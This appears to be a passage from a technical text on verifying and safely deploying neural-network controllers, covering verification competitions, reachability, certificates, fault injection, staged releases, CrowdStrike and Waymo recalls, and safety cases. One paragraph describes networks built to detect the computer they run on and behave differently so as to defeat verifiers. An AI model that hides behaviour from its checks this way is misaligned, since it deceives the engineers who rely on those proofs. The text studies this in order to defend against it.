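A neuron needs splitting only if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. Each such neuron can double the number of cases. If all 100 neurons in the cruise network needed splitting, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Most real questions are much easier because the bounds show at once that many neurons don't need splitting.

No known method avoids this growth on every network, because networks can represent logic puzzles. One standard type of puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check that condition:

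ReLU(C − A − B)

A neuron can check each condition in a 3-SAT puzzle, outputting 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Further neurons can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. Determining whether any input makes the network indicate that all conditions hold then solves the puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks built on this principle to test verifiers. A method that verified every network in polynomial time would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, and nobody has found one. The complete methods in use, which always reach a verdict given enough time, can therefore take exponentially long.

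### ACAS Xu

Much of the early work used an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, which consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as turning left. The system issues the one with the lowest score.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities to networks with ReLU neurons. They wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu, one of which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Checking a property on one network took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks did not finish.

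The 2026 competition gave verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 such checks. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took between one and three seconds for each of the first 45. The competition also included 50 new monotonicity properties, which typically require an output to move in only one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. The older proofs remain valid, but they cover only the properties that had been specified.

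### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for open-loop verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and this year there were 13. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 questions (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 92 per cent. A deliberately simple verifier, which looks for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, settled 46 per cent.

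The winner's results on individual benchmarks varied widely:

| Networks | Largest network (parameters) | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

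Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter classifier in under 30 seconds each, partly because some of these properties allow only a few pixels to change. The other three took about 18 minutes each. α,β-CROWN did not solve 77 questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters, because transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU.

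The organisers of each benchmark choose its difficulty, so the overall figure of 94 per cent is not the share of real questions that a developer could expect to settle. For one set of image classifiers, the organisers first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 ordinary questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 5 per cent timed out. They then picked 60 questions, favouring slow ones, and the winner settled 38 of these in the competition.

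### Wrong answers from verifiers

The organisers also counted 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. One unfinished tool produced 955 of them, mainly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. The other 180 came from seven tools, including the winner, which had one. The tools in second and third place had none.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to detect, and the organisers could penalise one only if another tool found a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, taking about a second for each. The next best tool proved 123 and spent up to 100 seconds on each. ACT may have a much better method, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark excludes most questions with easily found counterexamples, so its results can't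 settle whether ACT was right.

Benchmarks with known answers are more useful for finding such errors. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose properties they knew to be true, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug in popular verifiers. An engineer who relies on a proof should therefore run at least two independently written verifiers, preferably with different methods of calculating bounds.

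### Following the cars for five seconds

An open-loop proof that the cruise network brakes in some situation does not establish that it brakes hard enough to keep the required gap. That depends on how the cars move and on the next command, which depends on the new gap. To cover the whole loop, verifiers calculate a reachable set, which contains all states the system can get to within a given time from a given set of starting states. For the cruise controller, the calculation goes as follows:

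1. Start with all the benchmark's starting states, with a gap of 79 to 100 m and a follower at up to 30.2 m/s.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's command for every state in that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound where the cars can be during the next 0.1 s. The lead car has only begun to brake and is still about 2 m/s faster, so the gap grows to between 79.2 and 100.2 m.
4. Check the gap rule for the whole set. At 30.2 m/s, the follower needs about 52 m, so every state is safe.
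5. Use the new set as the starting set and repeat until the network has given 50 commands.

The tools calculate a set that contains every reachable state, but it also contains some states that the cars can't actually reach. If the set includes too many of these, the proof fails even though the controller is safe. Suppose the network never speeds up during the manoeuvre, but the verifier can establish only that its command is at most e m/s². If the car responds instantly, the verifier must allow for a follower that travels up to 12.5e m further in five seconds and ends up 5e m/s faster. The smallest possible gap is then 67 − 12.5e, and the gap rule requires 52.3 + 7e. The proof succeeds only if

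67 − 12.5e ≥ 52.3 + 7e, so e ≤ 0.75 m/s²

The error from loose bounds also compounds at each step. A wider set of states gives the network a wider range of inputs, which loosens the bounds on its next command and so widens the next set. If each step widens the set by an extra 5 per cent, it is about 11 times too wide after 50 steps.

Part of the widening has the same cause as in the two-neuron example. A follower that has driven faster has a smaller gap, but separate ranges for speed and gap ignore that connection and include fast followers with large gaps. The better tools describe speed and gap with formulas in the same variables, so errors can cancel as they did in x − x.

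### Results of ARCH-COMP 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. Their proofs for the cruise controller took between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. A developer can therefore retrain this network and repeat the proof almost immediately, provided the new network is just as easy to analyse. Other systems were harder:

| System | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drone climbing to a set height | Two tools proved it | 33 s and 58 min |
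| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Two tools proved it | 135 s and 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, training on sets of states | All four proved it | 2 to 33 s |
| Simple aircraft model | Three tools found a violation | 2 to 7 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | One tool proved it for 40% of each starting range | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | One tool proved it for half the range of starting speeds | 7 s |

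The result for the pole covers only 2.6 per cent of the original combinations of starting values, because each of the four starting ranges was reduced to 40 per cent of its width. The cart's controller gives a command every 0.02 s, so the 10 s test has 500 steps. If the computed set of possible states became even 1 per cent too wide at each step, the error would compound and the final set would be about 145 times too wide.

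None of the simulations revealed a problem with the docking controller, so it may well be safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the tools' difficulty to the controller's unusual speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. A failed proof of this kind gives the developer no evidence that the controller is safe or that it is dangerous.

The obstacle benchmark suggests that proofs are easier when a controller is trained on whole sets of states instead of individual ones. This training was meant to keep the controller's behaviour predictable when the exact state was uncertain. One tool took 412 seconds on a controller trained on individual states and 2.3 seconds on one trained on sets, and a tool that had failed on the first controller succeeded on the second. The benchmark did not compare how quickly or smoothly the two controllers drove, so the second may drive worse.

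Another benchmark tests a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu in closed loop. A network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations that follow the advice. When the simulated pilot always chose the middle acceleration, three tools proved that the aircraft avoided a near collision from two of four starting speeds and found violations from the other two. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, only one starting speed was safe. An open-loop check would miss this difference because it leaves out the pilot. The tests don't cover pilots who mix their choices, so the proofs don't establish safety for every pilot who follows the advice.

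No network in ARCH-COMP had more than 1,000 neurons. Closed-loop verification is therefore practical for small controllers that receive a few measurements, but far from practical for the large networks that drive cars from camera images.

### Certificates trained with the controller

The cruise proof covers only five seconds from a fairly small set of starting states. A certificate can cover unlimited time because it only requires checking a single step. One such certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller makes V fall at every step, a system that starts with V below some limit stays below it forever. Barrier functions, which run-time filters also use, can similarly guarantee that the system stays within a safe set.

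When a system is too complicated for engineers to write such a function by hand, they can train a second network to act as V, often together with the controller. A verifier then checks the condition for every state in a region. If it finds a counterexample, the engineers add that state to the training data and train again. They don't need to trust the training process, because the proof depends only on the final check.

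| | Reachable sets | Learned certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | A fixed period, such as 5 s | Unlimited |
| States covered | A chosen starting set | The whole region in which the condition holds |
| Main difficulty | Bounds widen with each step | Training may not find a valid certificate |
| After retraining the controller | Repeat the calculation | Check the old certificate, and train a new one if it fails |

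VNN-COMP tested certificates by joining the controller, the certificate and a model of the plant into one large network. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 80 questions about a drone's Lyapunov function, proving 68 and refuting 12. No other tool settled more than nine. In a second benchmark, whose systems had two to six state variables, three tools settled all 12 questions about safety certificates, proving six and refuting six.

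These results are impressive for small systems, but the model of the drone was itself a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. The proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds after every operation. A VNN-COMP benchmark for an adaptive cruise controller shows how this difference can make a result ambiguous. Of the benchmark's 50 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while two other tools each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the tools must have disagreed on at least one property, yet none of them received a penalty.

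This could happen because of the competition's scoring rules. A counterexample that missed the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001 earned full points, because rounding could account for the difference. However, it did not count as evidence against another tool's proof. This is a fair way to score a competition, but an engineer needs a clear answer and can get one by proving a slightly stricter property, such as that the gap stays at least 0.1 m above the minimum.

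A margin allows for ordinary rounding, but it isn't enough for every network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect details of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its calculations, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable to them. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but a standard proof can't rule one out when the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

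A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run in the car, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 C test programs with known answers, ranging from single neurons to whole networks. General software verifiers can analyse them because they are ordinary C files. The proof then applies to the program's actual arithmetic, but it also has to cover every rounding step. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed networks take much more computation.

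### Checking the proof separately

A verifier is a large program, often written for speed, and its own code has no proof. It can instead write down its reasoning for a much smaller program to check. In the two-neuron example, call the neurons' outputs p and q. To show that y can't reach 0.1 when x is positive, the verifier has to show that these conditions contradict each other:

p = x, q = x, y = p − q, y ≥ 0.1

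Substituting the first two into the third gives y = 0, and the last condition then becomes 0 ≥ 0.1, which is false. The verifier only has to record how to combine the conditions to reach a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, such a combination exists whenever linear conditions have no solution. The checker repeats the arithmetic for each case that branch and bound produced and confirms that no case is missing.

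Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a checker of this kind in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They wrote it in Imandra, a system for programming and theorem proving, and proved it sound. A bug in the verifier could then prevent it from producing a valid proof, but could not cause the checker to accept an invalid one. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

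Proof checking catches errors in the verifier, but not rounding errors on the car's computer, a wrong model of the car or a badly chosen property. It is also difficult to combine a proof about the network with proofs about the monitor and fallback. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network into a general theorem prover may crash the prover, because even networks considered small can have tens of millions of parameters. Engineers therefore need a way to use the verifier's result in the prover without loading the whole network.

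### When the plant differs from the model

A closed-loop proof requires equations for the plant, and small differences in those equations can reverse the result, as friction did in the experiment by Tran and colleagues. In another example, from ARCH-COMP, a controller has to swing a pendulum into a target range within half a second. Three tools modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 s, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth could only analyse a controller that responds continuously, and found a starting position from which the pendulum arrives too late. The network and the pendulum were the same, so only the timing of the commands caused the different results.

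The usual remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model. For the cruise controller, the engineer could let the follower's real acceleration differ from the modelled one by up to 0.5 m/s², to allow for slopes, headwinds and load. By the earlier calculation, the proof can tolerate about 0.75 m/s² of total error, so the verifier's bounds would have to be accurate to within 0.25 m/s². A larger allowance covers more real cars but makes the proof more likely to fail. The proof can't show how far real cars depart from the model, so engineers also have to measure that.

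### Images without a specification

The cruise network receives five measurements, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation with a few inequalities. For a network that receives camera images, the natural requirement is to report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. But engineers have no formula over pixel values that defines "contains a pedestrian", and if they did, they could use it in place of the network.

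Researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that the network's classification of one labelled photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In the transformer benchmark, that amount was 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but a person could not tell them apart from the original. It does not cover a photograph of a different pedestrian on a different street.

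Verification can also cover more realistic input changes, but these are still very small. One VNN-COMP benchmark moves a camera around a room by amounts such as 0.01 mm, the distance a car at 30 m/s travels in a third of a microsecond. The best tools proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties.

Training a network for such proofs can also make it less accurate. Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95 per cent of the test images in a standard set of small images, but without comparable guarantees. The best classifier that the organisers trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 labelled 84 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 66 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255, the best figures were 58 and 35 per cent.

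### Replies to the perception problem

One reply is to leave perception out of the proof and start from the measurements it produces. For the cruise controller, the proof might assume that the estimated gap is within 2 m of the true one. The verifier widens the range of gaps that the network may receive by 2 m in each direction and repeats the calculation. Engineers then have a specific requirement to test the perception software against, instead of a vague one. But the proof does not cover cases where the software misses the lead car completely, because the error is then far larger than 2 m. Evidence about missed vehicles has to come from testing, a different sensor or a monitor.

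A second approach is to train a model of the camera. A generator network produces an image from the true state and a few numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers join it to the driving network. The combined network has only a few inputs, and engineers can state the requirement in terms of the true state. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway from camera images. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's properties and proved 59 of them.

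The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training data contained no wet taxiways at night, it probably can't draw one for any values of the two numbers that describe the surroundings. The generator may also draw images that don't match the state. In another benchmark, a generator had to draw a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimated the distance from the picture. The best tools found a mismatch in 12 of 21 cases. Either network could have caused the mismatch, and the proof can't show which one did.

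A third reply is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. Two of the VNN-COMP tools use conformal prediction to offer this for networks too large for exact methods. Plain sampling gives a simpler guarantee. If 3,000 random inputs all give safe outputs, then by the rule of three at most about one in 1,000 inputs gives an unsafe one. This holds for a network of any size, provided the samples resemble the inputs in use.

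Sampling can also miss rare failures that a systematic search would find. SobolBox, a competition tool that relies on sampling and optimisation, returned answers to all 21 questions about the vehicle generator, but two answers were wrong. When the tool reports that a property holds, its developer describes the result as high-confidence but unsound.

A rate of one unsafe output in 1,000 is also far too high for a controller that decides ten times a second, since it would allow an unsafe command every 100 seconds on average. To support the fault tree's target of 7 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous commands per hour, an engineer would need about 1.5 trillion safe samples. A fast graphics processor could run the small cruise network that many times within hours. It is harder to choose inputs that match what the car will meet on the road, including situations too rare to appear in any recording.

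## Testing, updating and approving the assembled system

A cruise controller can have a verified network, a proved switch and a reliable watchdog, yet still fail because of how the parts are connected. For example, the fallback controller may draw its power through the same fuse as the computer it replaces. Engineers find such faults by deliberately breaking the assembled system and measuring what happens.

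### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and recording how the system responds. Engineers usually begin on a bench, with the real computers, relays and brake unit connected to a simulated car. They can run thousands of tests this way, and a simulated crash does no damage. They then repeat some of the tests on a closed track, which can reveal problems that the simulation leaves out, such as brakes that respond slowly in the cold.

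In each run, testers measure the detection time, from the fault to the alarm, and the takeover time, from the alarm until the standby or fallback controls the car. Across all runs, they calculate the share of faults that the system caught. The longest times matter more than the averages because a single slow takeover can cause a crash.

Response times also depend on when in the cycle the fault occurs. If the computer kicks the watchdog every 100 ms and the watchdog allows 120 ms between kicks, a hang just after a kick takes 120 ms to detect, but one just before the next kick takes only 20 ms. The test equipment should therefore inject faults at random points in the cycle and measure the response times with its own clock.

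Tests that inject power faults should include brief dips, because a dip may restart one computer but not the other. A test that simulates a frozen radar should keep sending the last distance with fresh time stamps. Otherwise, a simple age check would catch the fault, and the test would not exercise the check on the distance itself.

A plausible wrong output is the hardest fault to produce. A command of 500 m/s² would fail a range check, so the tester can instead replay a command that was correct in another scene, or halve every braking command. Repeating the test with errors of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² shows how large an error can be before a monitor detects it. The engineers then have to show that the car keeps a safe gap when an error is too small to be detected.

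A correct input can also disappear during a manoeuvre. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Testers can reproduce the blocked view by hiding the officer at different moments.

### A test sheet for the cruise controller

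The limits below apply at 30 m/s with the required gap of 52 m. Times run from the fault unless the table gives another starting point.

| Injected fault | Alarm within | New controller takes effect within |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer loses power | 50 ms | 80 ms (standby) |
| Both computers lose power | 120 ms | 0.4 s (fallback) |
| Network's commands stop for 200 ms | 120 ms | 0.4 s (fallback) |
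| Radar repeats its last distance | 0.5 s | 0.8 s (fallback) |
| Radar reads 15 m too long | 0.5 s | 0.8 s (fallback) |
| Network keeps commanding 2 m/s² | Before the gap reaches the monitor's minimum | 0.4 s after the alarm (fallback) |
| None, for 300 hours of recorded driving | No alarm | No takeover |

The 0.8 s limit comes from a severe emergency in which the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower accelerates at 2 m/s², until the fallback brakes it at 6 m/s². The cars stop 0.4 m apart if the fallback's brakes take effect after 0.8 s, and 17 m apart if they take effect after 0.4 s.

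If the team runs each of the six faults 60 times and the system passes every run, the rule of three implies that it misses fewer than about one in 120 faults from this mixture. For any single fault, the 60 runs show only that it misses fewer than about one in 20. Neither figure covers faults the team didn't inject. The last row matters just as much as the others, because a system could pass all of them by raising alarms constantly.

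### Failover drills

A drill forces a switch to the standby during normal operation, with the usual staff on duty. The standby should then stay in control for a day or so, because an overheating power supply or a program that slowly uses up its memory may not show in the first minute. The team should also practise switching back.

With more frequent drills, operators find a failed standby sooner. In the earlier downtime example, hidden failures left the standby unable to work about 0.4 per cent of the time when it was tested monthly. Weekly drills would reduce that to about 0.1 per cent.

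Engineers should run the first drills where a failure does no harm, such as on a closed track or with a boiler at low load. They should run later drills at difficult moments, such as during hard braking or while an update is half installed. Twelve faults already make 66 pairs, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Engineers therefore choose the pairs that the fault tree shows to be dangerous.

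Drills also test people, so the team should record how long the operators take to notice the fault, who decides to act, and whether they can still reach each other when the main phone line is down. After the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, a robotaxi company has good reason to rehearse losing its servers and remote staff for every car at once.

### Regression tests

Any update, including a change to the weights, the maps or an alarm threshold, can invalidate these results. Each release therefore starts with regression tests, which repeat the tests that the previous version passed. The team also has to repeat any proof about the network and recalibrate any monitor that uses the network's internal values.

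An average score can hide new failures. Suppose the old network passes 9,900 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new one passes 9,950. The new network may have fixed 80 failures and introduced 30 others. Engineers need to examine those 30 scenes, because drivers and other road users may depend on the system handling them as safely as it did before.

Waymo had a regression of this kind with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, its cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

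The new predictions might well have scored better in a test of predictions alone. The problem appeared only when they were combined with the older feature. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions.

The fix's effectiveness is disputed. Claims Journal reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, has also looked into incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026.

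### Running the new model without authority

After the regression tests, the new model can run in ordinary cars alongside the old one, in what engineers call shadow mode. It receives the same inputs and computes commands, but these go only to a log. A hundred cars, each driving ten hours a day, produce 36 million pairs of commands daily. If one pair in 100,000 differs by more than 1 m/s², the team gets 360 disagreements a day to investigate.

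Shadow mode exposes no one to the new model's errors, but it can't show the consequences of the new model's commands. Suppose the new model brakes 0.5 m/s² less than the old one for four seconds. If it were in control, the gap ahead would end up 4 m shorter. In shadow mode the old model controls the braking, so the new one is never tested on how it handles the shorter gap. Engineers can partly make up for this by starting a simulation at each disagreement and putting the new model in control.

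The shadow model must also not slow the live one, so each needs its own reserved processor time and memory. The shadow model must have no connection to the throttle or brakes.

### How long a small group must run

The next step is to give the new model control of a small group of cars. Suppose the old model fails at a known rate of λ per hour and the group drives for a total of T hours. The expected number of failures is at most λT if the new model is no worse, and 2λT if its failure rate is twice as high.

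Ten expected failures are enough for a useful test. The operator could withdraw the new version if it has 16 or more. Assuming independent failures, a version with the old rate would reach 16 by bad luck about 5 per cent of the time, while a version with twice the rate would reach it 84 per cent of the time. The group therefore has to run for

T = 10 / λ

The table applies this to 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day. The first three rates are invented.

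| Event | Old rate | Hours needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback takes over | 1 in 100 hours | 1,000 | 1 day |
| Needless hard braking | 1 in 1,000 hours | 10,000 | 10 days |
| Minor collision | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 million | 2.7 years |
| Dangerous wrong command, at the fault tree's limit | 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 143 million | About 390 years |

A small group can therefore show within days that a new version brakes needlessly, but it is very unlikely to reveal that very rare failures have become twice as common. The calculation also assumes that the group drives in the same conditions as the rest of the fleet.

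Waymo's school-bus filing lists 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about one every four days. At that rate, a tenth of the fleet would have averaged one about every six weeks. That group would have had to go about four months without a citation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fix had reduced the rate. Driving past real school buses on a test course would have produced evidence much faster.

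### Stop rules

The operator can check the results as they arrive instead of waiting for all T hours. After N failures in T hours, this ratio measures how much better a doubled rate explains the results than the old rate does:

2ᴺ × e^(−λT)

Each failure doubles the ratio, and every hour without one reduces it slightly. The operator stops the release when the ratio reaches 16 and widens it when the ratio falls to 0.21. These thresholds keep the chance of wrongly stopping a good version at about 5 per cent and the chance of missing a doubled failure rate at about 20 per cent.

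The old rate of needless braking was one in 1,000 hours. Six failures in the first 1,000 hours give a ratio of 64 × 0.37 ≈ 24, so the release stops. If there are no failures, the release can widen after about 1,600 hours. On average, this method needs roughly half as many hours as the fixed test.

The team should write down the rule for stopping the release before the release begins, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. The rule should also stop the release, without requiring statistical evidence, after any single serious event, such as a collision that the old version would probably have avoided.

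### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a file of patterns for detecting attacks. More than 8 million computers crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the definition of the patterns, which had 21 fields, and the program on each computer, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests and earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new file required a comparison in that field, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. A checking program had passed the file because it was written as if 21 values would be supplied.

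CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the pattern files were configuration data, which reached customers by a separate route without those stages. Maps, alarm thresholds and a neural network's weights are also data that a program reads. They can change how a car drives, so they need the same precautions as code.

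CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but those already crashing needed repair, at first by hand. The number of computers online did not return to about 99 per cent of its usual level until 29 July. Releasing the file to 1,000 computers first would very probably have exposed the fault within minutes, because the crashes were so frequent. The company has since added release stages with a waiting period after each, and tests that use a specific value in every field.

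### Rolling back

Rollback means returning to the previous version. Since a car with a bad update may be unable to contact its operator, it should keep the old version in its own storage and load it automatically after, say, three failed starts. It also needs the old version's monitor settings and maps. The rollback should happen while the car is parked, and the team should practise it like any other failover.

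Reverting to the old version doesn't help if it has the same defect or a worse one. The operator then has to restrict where and when the cars drive until a better version is ready.

### Gaps that service exposed

Waymo did this in April 2026 after an empty car came to deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and continued at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from conditions in which such floods were likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), dated 6 May, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads, and the restrictions as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a final one.

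The car detected the flood but then responded wrongly, so a better flood detector would not have solved this problem. Restricting the operating domain is a good first response because it works without a full understanding of the cause, but it also takes the service away from places where people want to use it.

Construction zones proved harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the defect to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

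The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and let remote staff help more.

The fix did not stop the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. After California banned its cars from freeways, Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide, and in late November it recalled 4,488 vehicles while still working on a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these later incidents. The published counts don't include how many closures the cars passed correctly, so we can't tell whether the June software reduced the incident rate.

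Fifteen of the 24 events happened on three days, probably because several cars with the same software met the same closure. The failures were not independent, so counting different closures is more informative than counting cars. A small test group could easily miss such a defect. On average, 100 cars picked at random from the 3,871 would have had 0.3 of the first 13 events.

Waymo's filings don't show whether a trained network or a written rule caused either defect. But both defects appeared in service, in situations that the company's testing and release process had not dealt with. Each situation should become a permanent regression test, with several variations, so that the developer doesn't fix only the exact arrangement of cones that caused the incident.

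### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. It also records the assumptions behind each claim and what would prove the claim wrong. Test reports alone lack this structure, so a reader can't easily tell whether together they support the main claim.

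The main claim for the cruise controller could be that, on motorways in dry or wet weather at up to 120 km/h, the car fails to slow behind a braking vehicle at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | Hazard analysis, incident records | An unlisted hazard, such as accelerating on an exit |
| Hardware faults rarely disable braking | Failure rates, fault injection, drills | A shared fuse or cable |
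| With accurate measurements, the monitor and fallback prevent a collision | Proofs, brake tests | Worn tyres, or a car that cuts in |
| Radar and camera together overestimate the gap at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour | Sensor tests, road data | Spray that affects both |
| The evidence applies to the installed version | File hashes, regression tests, staged release | An untested map or threshold |

The fourth claim is the weakest. The fault tree's figure of 10⁻⁸ assumes that the camera check misses only one radar error in 1,000. If it misses one in 100, because spray tends to affect both sensors, the rate rises to 10⁻⁷, which uses up the entire target. Showing the lower rate directly would take 300 million hours without a joint error. The monitor can't make up for this because it uses the same measurements.

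A change to the design could strengthen the claim much more than further test driving would. The car could slow down whenever spray reduces the camera's range, which would make larger errors harmless, or the developer could remove heavy rain from the operating domain. One of the main uses of a safety case is to find where such a change would help most.

A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Someone who did not write the safety case should therefore try to refute each of its claims. The operator should also reopen the case when experience in service contradicts it. For example, the Phoenix closures would have contradicted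 any claim that the cars recognised closed ramps.

### How current rules treat learned parts

Rules differ on whether a developer must provide evidence about the learned model itself or may rely on a verified check and leave the model largely unexplained.

| Rule | Status | Treatment of a learned part |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, general industry | Second edition, 2010 | Suits a learned part kept outside the safety function |
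| ISO/IEC TS 22440, general industry | Still a draft in 2025 | Evidence depends on the part's role and technology |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | Evidence about the model and its data |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | Third edition, 2023 | Either approach, if the safety case supports it |
| EASA's proposals, aviation | Published for comment in November 2025 | Evidence about the model and its data |
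| ED-324/ARP6983, aviation | Still a draft in 2025 | Evidence about the model and its development |
| ASTM F3269, aircraft | 2021 edition | Accepts a bounded part behind a run-time check |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force, with these duties postponed | Evidence about the system and its data |

IEC 61508 predates modern neural networks. It advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, and its software methods rely on written requirements. The easiest way to comply is to keep the network outside the safety function and apply the standard to the monitor, switch and fallback. ISO/IEC TS 22440 builds on a 2024 technical report, which distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that can't affect one. The report also separates models that existing methods can assess from those that need additional evidence.

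For cars, *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (Vyas and Xu, 2024) distinguishes functional safety, which deals with malfunctions, from the safety of the intended functionality, which deals with hazards that arise even when a system works as designed. Waymo's flood and construction problems are closer to hazards of the second kind. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers shortfalls in the intended function. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI, with requirements for the training data, the model and its monitoring in service. UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not prescribe a particular design or number of test miles.

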